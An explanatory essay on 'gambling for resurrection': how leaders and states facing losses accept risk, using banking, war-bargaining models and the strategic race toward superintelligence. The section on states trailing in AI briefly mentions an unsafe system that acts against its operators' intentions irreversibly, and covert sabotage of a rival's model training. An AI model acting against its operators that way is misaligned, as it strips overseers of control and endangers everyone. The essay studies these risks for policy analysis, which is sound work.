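# Gambling for resurrection and risk acceptance by states facing losses

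## What it means for a state to gamble when it is losing

Gambling for resurrection means taking a risky course, even one that is worse on average, because only an unlikely success would save one's position. Economists applied the phrase to failing banks before political scientists applied it to leaders who start, prolong or widen a war because they would lose office if they chose peace. It is part of a larger subject, how governments facing losses treat risk, which psychologists, historians and game theorists have also studied.

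Such a choice looks like a mistake. War destroys lives and property on both sides, so two governments that roughly agree on how a war will end can both do better by settling on those terms now. Yet governments do seem to have turned down settlements within their reach and taken courses that were worse on average. In January 1917 Germany's leaders chose unrestricted submarine warfare, expecting it to bring war with the United States. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, interpret this decision as a gamble by men who needed a victory to stay in power.

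The same question arises over strategic AI, meaning AI capable enough to shift the balance of power between states. A state that is behind in the technology may come to believe that the leading state will soon be too far ahead to catch. Some of its options at that point could end in catastrophe for everyone.

### From insolvent banks to losing leaders

Gambling for resurrection is easiest to follow in banking, where the standard case is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, lent out deposits as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates surged between 1979 and 1981, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. According to *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast 1991), 85 percent of the roughly 3,750 federally insured thrifts lost money in 1981, and the industry's net worth at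 market prices had vanished. Regulators merged or liquidated some of the worst cases but let many insolvent thrifts stay open.

The owner of an insolvent thrift holds worthless shares. If he lends cautiously, the thrift stays insolvent. If he lends to a speculative property developer and the loan fails, the thrift is still insolvent, and the federal insurer, backed by taxpayers, covers the extra loss. If the loan pays off, he keeps the profit and the thrift may become solvent again. He will therefore make the loan even when loans of that kind lose money on average. The economist Edward Kane called such institutions "zombies". In *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, Kane (1987) blamed Congress and the insurer, as poor agents of taxpayers, for leaving them open.

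The insurance fund's estimated shortfall grew quickly. In late 1985 the chief thrift regulator told Congress that the fund needed another $14–15 billion. Nearly two years later, when Congress voted $10.8 billion, the estimated shortfall had reached $50 billion, and by 1989 it was $200 billion. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history from the federal agency that insures bank deposits, counts 59 failures in 1987 at an estimated cost of $5.7 billion, then 190 in 1988 at $46.7 billion. Some of that jump must reflect old losses regulators had put off recognising. Romer and Weingast say only that gambling "may well have been largely responsible" for the growth of the problem.

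Romer and Weingast put more weight on who let the thrifts gamble. Congress kept the deposit insurer short of money and pressed regulators to be lenient, so thrifts with strong reasons to gamble were also allowed to. Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, pointed out in a comment printed with their chapter that commercial banks had almost identical deposit insurance but produced no disaster of comparable size. A motive to gamble was evidently not enough without slack supervision. Litan attributed the difference to capital standards, the rules on how much of their own money owners must keep at stake, which regulators had all but abandoned for thrifts.

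A head of government also answers to people who can remove him. Downs and Rocke (1994) used this relationship to apply the banking idea to war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. Citizens know far less than their leader about a foreign conflict and cannot tell whether starting it was wise, so they judge him by how it turns out. The threat of removal after a failure restrains adventurous leaders. But once a war is going badly, the same threat gives the leader a reason to continue it, because stopping would trigger his removal at once.

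Romer and Weingast printed the phrase "gambling for resurrection" in quotation marks, as an expression already in use, in January 1991. Accounts of the term often trace it to Downs and Rocke's 1995 book, *Optimal Imperfection?*, though their article had appeared in the *American Journal of Political Science* in May 1994.

### Variance, risk acceptance and the reference point

Ordinary talk about "taking risks" mixes up ideas that a simple lottery can separate. In this example, the possible endings of a war range from 0 (total defeat) to 100 (total victory). A losing government can accept a settlement worth 40, but its generals propose an offensive with an even chance of ending the war at 60 or at 20.

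The offensive's average outcome is also 40. It differs from the settlement only in variance, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. The settlement's variance is zero. Each outcome of the offensive lies 20 points from the average, so its variance, the mean of the squared distances, is 400. Risk acceptance is a preference for a gamble over a certain outcome equal to the gamble's average, so a government that picks the offensive here is risk-accepting and one that picks the settlement is risk-averse. Commanders can often create variance deliberately. Goemans and Fey give the example of stripping troops from one part of the front to mass them at another, which raises the chances of both a breakthrough and a collapse.

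If the chance of success falls to one in five, the offensive averages 28, twelve points worse than the settlement, and a government would need a strong taste for risk to choose it for the country's sake. But if the leader's selectorate, the people whose support he needs to stay in office, will remove him for any result below 50, he is certain to lose office under the settlement and has a 20 percent chance of keeping it with the offensive. If he cares only about staying in office, he will order the offensive, even if its chance of success is one in a hundred.

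He would also order it if failure meant 0 rather than 20, since he is out of office either way. This indifference to how bad the failure is makes the pure case most dangerous, and real leaders probably do not share it fully. Losing office after a total defeat may be much worse for a leader than losing it after a moderate setback, as Goemans and Fey point out when discussing possible extensions of their model.

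Whether the lottery's outcomes of 20, 40 and 60 count as gains or losses depends on the reference point, the state of affairs against which a person judges them. A government that compares them with its prewar position, say 70, sees three losses. It is then in the domain of losses, meaning that all the outcomes it expects fall below its reference point. A government in the same military situation that feared a collapse to 10 last month, and measures from there, sees three gains.

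### Three explanations that often run together

One explanation is that a leader gambles because he would lose office if he settled, while soldiers and citizens would suffer most of the harm if the gamble failed.

Another explanation is psychological. According to prospect theory, which describes how people choose under risk, people accept more risk when every option looks like a loss. A leader might do so even without fearing for his job.

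The remaining explanation is that a declining state may expect a settlement reached today not to last, because its rival will grow stronger and be free to demand more. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once it has grown stronger. The declining state may then prefer a preventive attack, fighting now because it expects to be weaker later, even if its leader is not selfish and has no unusual attitude to loss. Such an attack need not be gambling for resurrection, because when the years after the settlement are counted, war may be the better choice on average for the country as well as for its leader.

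A losing war tends to threaten the leader, feel like a loss and weaken the state all at once. The explanations for gambling lead to different predictions when only one of these conditions changes.

If leaders gamble because of what they personally stand to lose, a leader who is safe in office, or a successor whom nobody blames for the war, should settle on terms that a threatened leader refused. An offer of safe retirement should persuade a threatened leader to settle even when a better offer to the country does not. Neither the leader's personal position nor an offer of retirement should matter much if the state is gambling because of a rational calculation about its decline.

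If the psychology of losses drives a state to gamble, its choice should change when its reference point changes, even if the outcomes and their odds stay the same. A government that has accepted the loss of a province should stop taking risks to recover it. People with no office to defend should show the same pattern, which can be tested in a laboratory.

If states gamble because they are declining, the trend in their relative power should matter more than the present gap. A state that is far behind but stable has little reason to strike, while one that is still ahead but declining may have a strong reason. The motive should weaken when the rival finds a credible way to limit its own future actions, such as accepting inspections, even if the leader's domestic troubles continue.

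These differences also change the remedy. Reassurance from the leading state addresses a commitment problem, but it does little to help a leader whose supporters will punish him for accepting it.

### The gambles open to a state trailing in AI

A state can trail in AI for years without being in a losing position. It begins to have reason to gamble when its government doubts that ordinary effort will close the gap and expects the leading state to reach a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals. The trailing state then has four risky options.

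- It can deploy a system whose safety is unproven, cutting short the tests that would show whether operators can control it. Success would close the gap. In the worst failure the system acts against its operators' intentions, at a scale they cannot reverse.
- It can sabotage the leading state's project, by damaging computing centres, corrupting software or recruiting insiders. Success would buy time. Exposure would invite retaliation and might push the leading state to hurry.
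- It can make an armed attack on the project or on the industry that supplies it. This could set the rival back further than sabotage would, at the price of open war.
- It can hand military decisions to unreliable systems, hoping that speed will make up for weaker forces. The danger is an attack that nobody intended, for instance after a system has mistaken an exercise for an assault.

Any of these could end in a shared disaster, one that harms all the rivals regardless of which of them caused it. Unsafe deployment is the most direct route, because the technology's failure can itself be the disaster, even if no enemy responds. Armed attack could lead to disaster through escalation, especially between states with nuclear weapons. The risk from delegating military decisions depends on which decisions are delegated, since an error in routing supplies stays local while an error in nuclear warning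 might have wider effects. Sabotage is the least direct route because it requires a further step, such as retaliation that grows into war or damage to the safeguards of a powerful system that keeps running.

The comparison with the thrifts weakens here. A thrift owner could lose only shares that were already worthless, and somebody else paid the rest. A leader who brings about a shared disaster may die in it with his family and supporters. That should restrain even a selfish leader, unless he expects to be killed anyway when he loses power or thinks the disaster is too unlikely to matter. Evidence from wars in which the worst result was a lost throne may therefore overstate how readily governments would risk a shared disaster.

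How much restraint to expect from a coldly calculating state depends on its enmity, meaning how bad it judges a rival's victory to be on a scale where a shared disaster counts as 1. Suppose the rival will certainly win unless the state gambles. The gamble has a 30 percent chance of drawing level, which for simplicity counts as 0, a 10 percent chance of shared disaster, and a 60 percent chance that the rival wins anyway. If the state's enmity is 0.25, accepting defeat means a loss of 0.25. The gamble's expected loss is 0.10 from the disaster plus 60 percent of 0.25, which also comes to 0.25. A government would therefore gamble if its enmity were higher than 0.25 and wait if it were lower. This calculation includes neither psychological bias nor any threat to the leader.

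### What the evidence has to settle

Would a government falling behind in strategic AI accept a gamble that could end in a shared disaster, and if so, which of the three motives would drive it? To answer this, we need to know not just whether losing leaders take risks, but whether they do so when the worst outcome would destroy their own state too, and when they are losing a technological race, possibly in peacetime and with no front line to show how badly they are doing.

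No single kind of evidence is enough to show how states behave when they are losing. A formal model establishes what follows from its assumptions, but whether those assumptions hold has to be checked separately. Goemans and Fey concede that models like theirs are hard to test statistically, because a test needs detailed information on what leaders expected from a war and what they valued. Experiments can vary the reference point and hold everything else fixed, but the stakes are small and the participants usually do not govern. Historical cases have real stakes, but the motives in them are hard to separate, and historians have more reason to study a spectacular gamble than a quiet surrender. Large datasets correct for that selection but rely on crude measures. War games can put players into an AI crisis, though without the deaths that bad choices could cause in a real one. Current government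 behavior involves the right actors and the right technology, but it may be too early for any government to believe that it has lost.

*Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) found evidence against what it describes as a commonly held view in the banking literature, that distressed banks gamble. That view follows from the theory that insolvent owners should gamble, and the thrift crisis seems to support it. A later version of the paper, *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (2020), examined American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. It counted a bank as distressed when it fell in the bottom tenth both for capital and for a standard measure of distance from default. In the following year, the typical distressed bank cut its dividends, reduced its lending and became less risky. Outside crisis periods, its ratio of capital to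 assets rose by about 0.8 percentage points. Even banks that went on to fail had been cutting assets and staff beforehand.

The result is an average, and Ben-David and colleagues say that some distressed banks may still have gambled. They also cannot say how much more risk banks would have cut without the incentive to gamble. The average is useful to an insurer covering thousands of banks, but it is less reassuring about strategic AI, where one government behaving differently could be enough to cause a shared disaster.

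## Models of leaders who gamble to stay in office

The owner of an insolvent thrift gambles because the deposit insurer pays if he fails. A political leader has no insurer, so a model must explain why the people who keep him in office reward a long shot they would not choose themselves. In Downs and Rocke's model, they do so because they know less than their leader. Goemans and Fey, in a 2009 *Journal of Politics* article, get a similar result without any hidden information.

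### Citizens who can judge only by results

In Downs and Rocke's model, a leader decides whether to intervene in a foreign conflict, and citizens judge him by the result. They know less about the conflict than he does, and only he knows whether he is adventurous or timid. They want to restrain a leader who fights too readily and push one who is too passive.

An example with invented numbers shows how judging leaders by results deters reckless wars. Suppose an adventurous leader values keeping office at 1 and fighting a war at 0.5 however it ends, perhaps for the prestige. Citizens want a war only if it is more likely than not to succeed. If they never punish failure, he fights at any odds. If they remove him after every failure, his expected loss from fighting equals the chance of failure, so he fights exactly when that chance is below one half, as citizens want.

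Then a war that looked promising goes badly, and the chance of success falls to 10 percent. Citizens would want to stop if they knew this, but they will treat withdrawal as a failure. The leader therefore continues, because he is certain to lose office if he stops and has a 10 percent chance of keeping it if he doesn't.

Citizens could promise to forgive a leader who admits failure and withdraws. In this example, the promise would destroy the deterrent, because an adventurous leader could start a war with poor odds, enjoy the prestige, and pull out without penalty once it went wrong. Downs and Rocke therefore call gambling for resurrection a paradoxical effect of the deterrent.

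Judging leaders by results has other drawbacks. A leader may make the best possible decision in a hard case and still fail, and citizens then remove someone they would have wanted to keep. The rule can also make a timid leader too passive. If he gains nothing personally from fighting, he will refuse even a war with an 80 percent chance of success, because it puts his office at risk.

Leaders can have reason to gamble even when citizens act sensibly. Downs and Rocke argue in *Optimal Imperfection?* that uncertainty at home affects foreign policy more through the precautions people take because they know they could be mistaken than through the mistakes themselves. Removing leaders who fail is one such precaution. If the argument is right, better information should reduce gambling. A legislature that could see the military forecasts could punish a leader for continuing a hopeless war and spare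 one who ended it.

### A model without hidden information

Goemans and Fey assume that everyone knows how the war is going. Their leader cares only about staying in office, and he stays if more than half of the selectorate supports him. His chance of survival is approximately

Φ[√n(s(x) − 1/2)]

Here x is the outcome of the war, from 0 for his country's total defeat to 1 for its total victory, n is the number of people in the selectorate, and s(x) is the probability that any one of them supports him after outcome x. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from that curve falls below z. For example, Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(−2) is about 2 percent and Φ(2) is about 98 percent.

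The formula comes from counting supporters. If each person backs the leader with probability s, the number of supporters varies like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The average is n × s, which exceeds the half he needs by n(s − 1/2). The random variation around that average grows only with √n. Dividing the margin by √n gives √n(s − 1/2), and applying Φ converts this into a probability of survival. So chance matters less in a larger selectorate, and the leader's survival depends more sharply on whether s is above or below one half.

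Goemans and Fey simplify by using √n as the measure of random variation. The exact figure is √(n × s(1 − s)), which is about half as large when s is near one half, so the true curve is about twice as steep there. Using the exact figure strengthens the incentive to gamble in the example below.

If support rises linearly with the outcome, so that s(x) = x, the survival curve is S-shaped. It is almost flat near total defeat, steep around 0.5 and almost flat again near total victory. A leader at 0.3 has hardly any chance of survival, so falling to 0.1 barely lowers that chance, while rising by the same amount to 0.5 gives him an even chance. A leader at 0.7 is almost certain to survive, so rising to 0.9 barely improves his chance, while falling to 0.5 cuts it by about half.

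A leader who simply maximises his chance of keeping office can therefore accept risk when the war goes badly and avoid it when the war goes well, without any change of temperament. Goemans and Fey call this attitude to risk "institutionally-induced", meaning that it comes from the way his supporters respond to results. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that risk-acceptant leaders are rare. Goemans and Fey reply that his argument concerns leaders who would accept risk at every possible outcome, while the leaders in their model accept it only over the bad ones.

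This pattern closely resembles what prospect theory predicts, so we cannot tell which explanation is right by observing that a leader gambles while losing. But in prospect theory the turning point is the leader's reference point, which Goemans and Fey say scholars have struggled to identify in advance. In their model it depends on how much success the leader's supporters demand. A leader might see 0.6 as a painful loss and still settle for it because it was enough to keep him in office.

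### A worked example of survival in office

In this example, the selectorate has 200 people and s(x) = x. One leader is losing and can settle for 0.3, while another is winning and can settle for 0.7. The table compares settling with some gambles each leader might try.

| Leader's choice | Average outcome for the country | Leader's chance of keeping office |
|---|---|---|
| Losing leader settles for 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.2% |
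| Losing leader gambles: 40% chance of 0.6, 60% chance of 0.1 | 0.30 | 37% |
| Losing leader gambles: 40% chance of 0.6, 60% chance of 0 | 0.24 | 37% |
| Winning leader settles for 0.7 | 0.70 | 99.8% |
| Winning leader gambles: 60% chance of 0.9, 40% chance of 0.4 | 0.70 | 63% |

At 0.3, the formula gives Φ(14.14 × −0.2), or Φ(−2.83), which is about 0.2 percent. At 0.6, it gives Φ(1.41), or 92 percent. The losing leader has a 40 percent chance of reaching 0.6, and an outcome of 0.1 adds practically nothing, so the total is 40 percent of 92 percent, or about 37 percent.

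The losing leader's first gamble has the same average as the settlement, so choosing it shows risk acceptance. Lowering the bad outcome from 0.1 to 0 makes the gamble worse for the country by 0.06 on average but makes no practical difference to the leader. Choosing it anyway is gambling for resurrection. The winning leader's gamble has the same spread around a better average, but taking it would cut his chance of staying in office by more than a third.

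The losing leader would accept far worse odds than these. If success still meant 0.6 and failure meant total defeat, he would prefer the gamble to the settlement even if it succeeded only once in 390 attempts. The country's average outcome would then be less than 0.002.

Goemans and Fey also work out which gamble such a leader would choose from all those with the same average as the settlement. They draw a straight line from the bottom of the survival curve to the point higher up where it just touches the curve. The best gamble is between the outcomes at the two ends of that line. For the leader at 0.3, this means a 49 percent chance of about 0.61 and a 51 percent chance of total defeat, which gives him a 46 percent chance of survival. He gains nothing from a milder failure, so he accepts total defeat in the bad case to make the good case more likely. He also has little reason to aim for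 a triumph, because a result moderately above 0.5 is enough.

Even a leader who expects to survive may gamble if the margin is thin. If he settles at 0.55, he has a 76 percent chance of keeping office. A gamble between total defeat and 0.61 that still averages 0.55 would raise that chance to 85 percent. As the selectorate grows, the range of settlements over which such a leader gains by gambling shrinks towards one half.

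Better information would not remove the incentive to gamble here, since everyone already knows the odds. Goemans and Fey say that voters would be better off if they could commit to not punishing leaders who start at a disadvantage. Voters cannot make that commitment, because once a bad outcome arrives they have no reason to keep the leader.

Goemans and Fey's model also gives reason to doubt that replacing a leader will end a war. In Downs and Rocke's account, citizens punish failure to discourage reckless decisions, so they have little reason to punish a successor who inherited the war and ended it. In Goemans and Fey's formula, support depends only on x, regardless of who started the war, so a blameless successor would gamble too unless supporters judged him more leniently than his predecessor.

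### When the opponent buys peace

A gamble also affects the other side, which might prefer to prevent it by offering better terms. In Goemans and Fey's bargaining game, the first leader either offers a settlement or gambles. If he makes an offer, the second leader either accepts it or refuses and gambles. If the first leader gambles, the second can increase the variance of the war's outcome but cannot reduce it. Both leaders know the average outcome, as two armies might after fighting long enough to learn each other's strength.

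The result depends on how much each leader needs from the war. The first leader's support equals his country's share of whatever is in dispute, so he needs half of it for an even chance of staying in office. The second leader's support equals his country's share multiplied by α, which measures how much a given share satisfies his selectorate. For the same chance, he needs a share of 1/(2α), which is two thirds when α is 0.75 and two fifths when α is 1.25.

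Suppose the war favours the first leader, and the second will lose office unless something changes. Goemans and Fey prove that, when the selectorate is large enough, the first leader concedes enough to secure peace if α is greater than 1 and allows the gamble if α is less than 1. If α is greater than 1, the shares that the two leaders need add up to less than the whole, so a settlement can keep both in office. If α is less than 1, the shares add up to more than the whole, so saving the losing leader would endanger the winning one.

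If a war stands at 0.8 to 0.2 in the first leader's favour, each selectorate has 200 people, and α is 0.75, the second leader will give up his gamble only for a share of about 0.60. Conceding that share would leave the first leader with an 8 percent chance of staying in office. He therefore allows the gamble, which gives him a 76 percent chance of winning completely and staying in office and a 24 percent chance of a crushing reversal.

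If α is 1.25, the second leader will settle for a share of about 0.38. This leaves the first leader with 0.62 and a 95 percent chance of survival, compared with 82 percent if he allows the gamble. He therefore offers this settlement, even though it gives the losing side nearly twice what it could expect from fighting.

Goemans and Fey interpret the German submarine decision of 1917 as a case in which α was below 1. The theorem also suggests that a leader who can reward his supporters by other means, such as political reform, needs less from the war, which raises α and makes a settlement possible.

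The theorem's other part covers a war that favours the second leader. If the first leader is the one in danger, he gambles whatever the value of α. This result seems to depend a good deal on the rules of the game, which let the secure leader accept or refuse offers but not propose better terms. Goemans and Fey expect their main findings to hold if the two sides alternate offers, though they say the exact equilibrium would change. With α above 1, a secure leader who could make an offer would probably offer enough to secure peace here as well.

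### How much depends on the assumptions

Real leaders usually care about more than office. Goemans and Fey reply that letting leaders care about the war's outcome as well would not change the results much. This looks right for moderate gambles. A losing leader would refuse the gamble with a 40 percent chance of 0.6 and a 60 percent chance of 0 only if the difference between total defeat and total victory for his country were worth more than about six times as much to him as keeping office.

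With longer odds, a little concern for the country is enough to stop the leader from gambling. If the chance of reaching 0.6 is only one in ten and failure means total defeat, he refuses once w exceeds about 0.37. A leader would therefore have to care about almost nothing except office to accept odds of one in 390, but not to accept a moderately bad gamble.

The assumption that leaders can choose any gamble with the right average is also strong. Goemans and Fey acknowledge that the ideal gamble may not exist in practice, but they expect the general result to hold even when the available gambles are limited. Their examples of gambles include shifting troops along the front and trying something new, such as an untested weapon or a limited war that might grow. If the leader at 0.3 can find only a small gamble, with an even chance of ending up at 0.4 or 0.2, it still raises his chance of survival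 from 0.2 percent to about 4 percent. He would take it if it had no other drawbacks, but he would gain much less than from the ideal gamble.

War has no cost in the basic model. Goemans and Fey argue that the gambling leader strictly prefers his gamble, so he would still choose it if war had a cost or if extra variance lowered the average outcome. In the example, if fighting lowers both outcomes of the first gamble by 0.1, to 0.5 and 0, the leader still has a 20 percent chance of survival. But if war is costly for both sides, the opponent is more willing to make concessions for peace and the gambler is willing to accept less, so settlements should become possible in some cases where α is slightly below 1.

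The formula also assumes that supporters decide independently. Party members, generals and voters often move together, which makes a vote or a coup less predictable than if 200 people chose independently, so the curve would be flatter. With only 20 independent supporters, the leader at 0.3 has a 19 percent chance of staying in office if he settles and a 29 percent chance if he takes the first gamble. He still gambles, but he gains about 10 percentage points instead of 37.

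Goemans and Fey suggest that leaders with larger selectorates should have more extreme attitudes to risk, both when losing and when winning, but they leave the comparison between democracies and autocracies to further research. The size of the selectorate alone may be a poor guide to these attitudes, because a large electorate that reacts as a bloc could produce a flatter curve than a small council whose members decide separately.

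### Leaders who are secure or do not fear removal

A dictator may need the support of far less than half of his selectorate. Goemans and Fey say that their findings do not depend on majority rule. A lower threshold makes the leader more secure and gambling for resurrection rarer, because the war has to go much worse before he has reason to gamble. If the leader at 0.3 needs only a fifth of 200 supporters, he has a 92 percent chance of surviving a settlement. The gamble between 0.6 and 0.1 would reduce that chance to 45 percent, so he settles. He would still have reason to gamble if the expected outcome fell well below 0.2.

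If no result could cost the leader his office, the survival curve would be flat, and neither gambling nor caution would improve his chances of staying in power. The model would then not predict which he would choose. His choice would depend on his ambitions, his fear of decline or his personal attitude to loss, which could still lead him to start a disastrous war.

If a leader who can be removed expects a comfortable retirement, keeping office is worth little more to him than losing it, and even mild concern for his country can outweigh the difference. A promise of safety can have this effect only if he believes it. The formal model in *rulers and generals* describes a similar problem inside an army. A general sees local conditions that his ruler cannot, and the ruler decides after a battle whether to keep him. Whether the general uses what he knows depends on whether the ruler can commit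 to treating him humanely after dismissal.

Goemans and Fey's basic model gives every kind of removal the same value. Suppose instead that keeping office is worth 1, an ordinary dismissal 0, and removal after total defeat −1, because the victors or a mob might kill the leader. The gamble with a 60 percent chance of total defeat is then worth about −0.23 to the losing leader, so he settles. If he expects to be killed after any removal, settling is worth almost −1 and the gamble about −0.26, so he gambles. A leader has reason not to gamble when losing office in a catastrophe, such as a total defeat or a shared disaster, would be worse for him than losing it peacefully.

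The model applies to a state trailing in strategic AI only if the people who keep its leader in office care enough about the race to remove him for losing it. Voters may hardly notice that a foreign laboratory has moved ahead, and a leader whose support does not depend on the result has no reason to gamble. A leader who relies on generals or party officials could still have that incentive if they came to see a lost technological race as they would a lost war.

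## Models of states that attack before a rival pulls ahead

A declining state whose leader is secure in office and judges the odds correctly may still attack a rising rival, because the rival cannot bind itself to future restraint. James Fearon set out this commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

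### Why the rising state cannot buy peace

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each period. A war permanently decides who holds it and costs each side 0.1 per period. The declining state wins with probability 0.6 if it attacks in the current period and 0.2 if it attacks later. Both states know these figures, and both use a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that a prize of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 now. Holding the prize forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Dividing any such total by 10 gives a value per period.

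An attack today is worth 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5 per period, to the declining state. From tomorrow, war would be worth only 0.1 to it, so the rising state will offer no more than 0.1. The most the rising state can offer today is the whole prize. The declining state would then collect 1 today and 0.1 in every later period, for a total of 1.9, or 0.19 per period. This is less than the 0.5 it gets from attacking, so it attacks.

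War leaves the rising state with 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3 per period. A permanent split that gave the declining state between 0.5 and 0.7 would therefore be better for both sides than war, if anyone could enforce it. The declining state fears the settlement it would have to accept later. Fearon stressed that it need not expect a later attack.

In general, the declining state attacks when

p₁ − c > (1 − δ) + δ(p₂ − c)

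Here p₁ and p₂ are the state's chances of winning today and tomorrow, c is the cost of war and δ is the discount factor. If p₂ − c is negative, it counts as zero, because the state would rather accept nothing than fight.

With the other figures unchanged, the declining state does better by attacking whenever its chance of winning today is above 0.29, so it may attack even though it will probably lose. The speed of the decline matters more than today's strength. If the same fall from 0.6 to 0.2 came in eight steps of 0.05, the rising state could prevent an attack at every step by conceding 95 percent of the prize in the first period and a little less each time after that. Powell identified large, rapid shifts of power as the common cause of several kinds of war that Fearon had described separately.

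### A small chance of nuclear retaliation

Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation can make an attack unprofitable. Suppose retaliation would reduce the attacker's payoff by 4.5 per period, four and a half times the value of the prize, on top of the ordinary losses from war.

| Chance of retaliation | Expected cost of war | Value of attacking | Best peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
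| 5% | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

At a cost of 0.55, the declining state would not fight tomorrow even if the rising state offered it nothing. The best peace it can get gives it the whole prize today and nothing afterwards. That is worth 0.1 per period, compared with 0.05 for an attack. Attacking stops being better than peace once the cost reaches 0.5, which corresponds to a chance of retaliation of about 9 percent.

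### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival alone reach superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, or cause a shared disaster if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, using methods that range from covertly spoiling a model's training to destroying data centres.

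They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. A state that expects sabotage should hold back from a bid for dominance. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the proposal has rivals maintain the standoff by monitoring each other, communicating, developing means of sabotage, and building data centres in rural areas, where attacks would not endanger civilians.

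Promises of good behaviour would not replace the threat. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics of MAIM with what amounts to Fearon's commitment problem. They argue that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Even a rival that could bind itself never to attack might lose control of its own system, so a guarantee would have to cover safety as well as intentions.

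MAIM offers a way to avoid an attack that the worked example lacks, because a government can slow down an AI project, while the rising state in the example cannot help growing stronger. If rivals could see the government slowing the project, a sudden shift in power might become a series of small ones, and bargaining could keep up with them.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some American writers want a government project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach superintelligence before China does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind this proposal and ask what a rival would do if it shared them.

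The case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. The advantage would be decisive only if military capability increased suddenly, since rivals could match gradual progress, and if the technology undermined a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Under these assumptions, a well-informed nuclear power would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded.

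Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not grasp what is at stake, but that contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely at the scale required. Or the rival might believe it can win, but this requires a close race that the United States could lose.

Although an all-out nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as the superintelligence it feared, Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might expect to keep the conflict limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. The value of attacking depends heavily on that expectation. In the table above, an attack is worth half as much as the best peace when the chance of retaliation is 10 percent, but nearly three times as much when it is 5 percent.

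They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would instead do better by racing whatever the other did. If they are right, reliable verification could be enough to stop the race. In a less encouraging model from the research organisation RAND, incentives keep favouring faster development until states can use common knowledge of the global risks to coordinate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that including such risks in the model could create conditions for cooperation.

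*The Manhattan Trap* makes a good case that it is inconsistent to expect a decisive advantage while dismissing the danger of preventive attack. This argument does not establish whether governments expect such an advantage.

### Doubts about whether a trailing state would attack

Fearon himself is among the doubters. His chapter in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. A disarming first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together beforehand, and the defender could add decoys or hide weapons in new places. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny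 economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

In terms of the worked example, Fearon denies that a nuclear-armed state's position on vital matters would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 if a rival reached AGI first, so he sees little reason for a preventive attack. His argument does not apply to states without nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AGI could help a state seize less important territory.

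A government might still attack because it wrongly believed that its deterrent was about to fail. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the same collection that leaders' beliefs matter more to stability than the true state of the technology. He also suggests that China might not want to stop American progress. Its leaders might let the United States reach AGI first, copy what they could and expect to put the technology to better use. But he finds it plausible that the prospect of losing the race decisively could make them desperate.

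Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields. Most reports he had seen suggested that Chinese experts did not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. If Mazarr is right, the shift in power would resemble the eight small steps in the example. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with him. When Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that the United States and China were probably only months apart, so neither was likely to gain a decisive advantage, they replied that the most plausible path to dominance is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research without human help. With such recursion, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

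A trailing state may also misjudge how far behind it is, because it can see a rival's chips and data centres but not a better algorithm. AI Frontiers gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. An observer could make the opposite mistake by treating a stockpile of chips for ordinary cloud services as preparation for a bid for dominance.

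A state may attack over a decline that it considers unlikely, provided it expects to lose little by attacking. Suppose the declining state is unsure whether its chance of winning will fall to 0.2 or stay at 0.6. If there is no risk of retaliation, attacking today is the better choice once the state thinks a fall is more than about 14 percent likely. With a 5 percent chance of retaliation, the threshold rises to about 29 percent. Each side may also fear that the other is about to strike because of a false alarm, which gives it a further reason to attack first.

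In her chapter of the same collection, Sarah Kreps says the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes developers cut corners. The worked example also gives some reason to doubt Kreps's remedy. The declining state in that example attacks because it knows exactly what is coming, and a faster shift leaves less room for a settlement.

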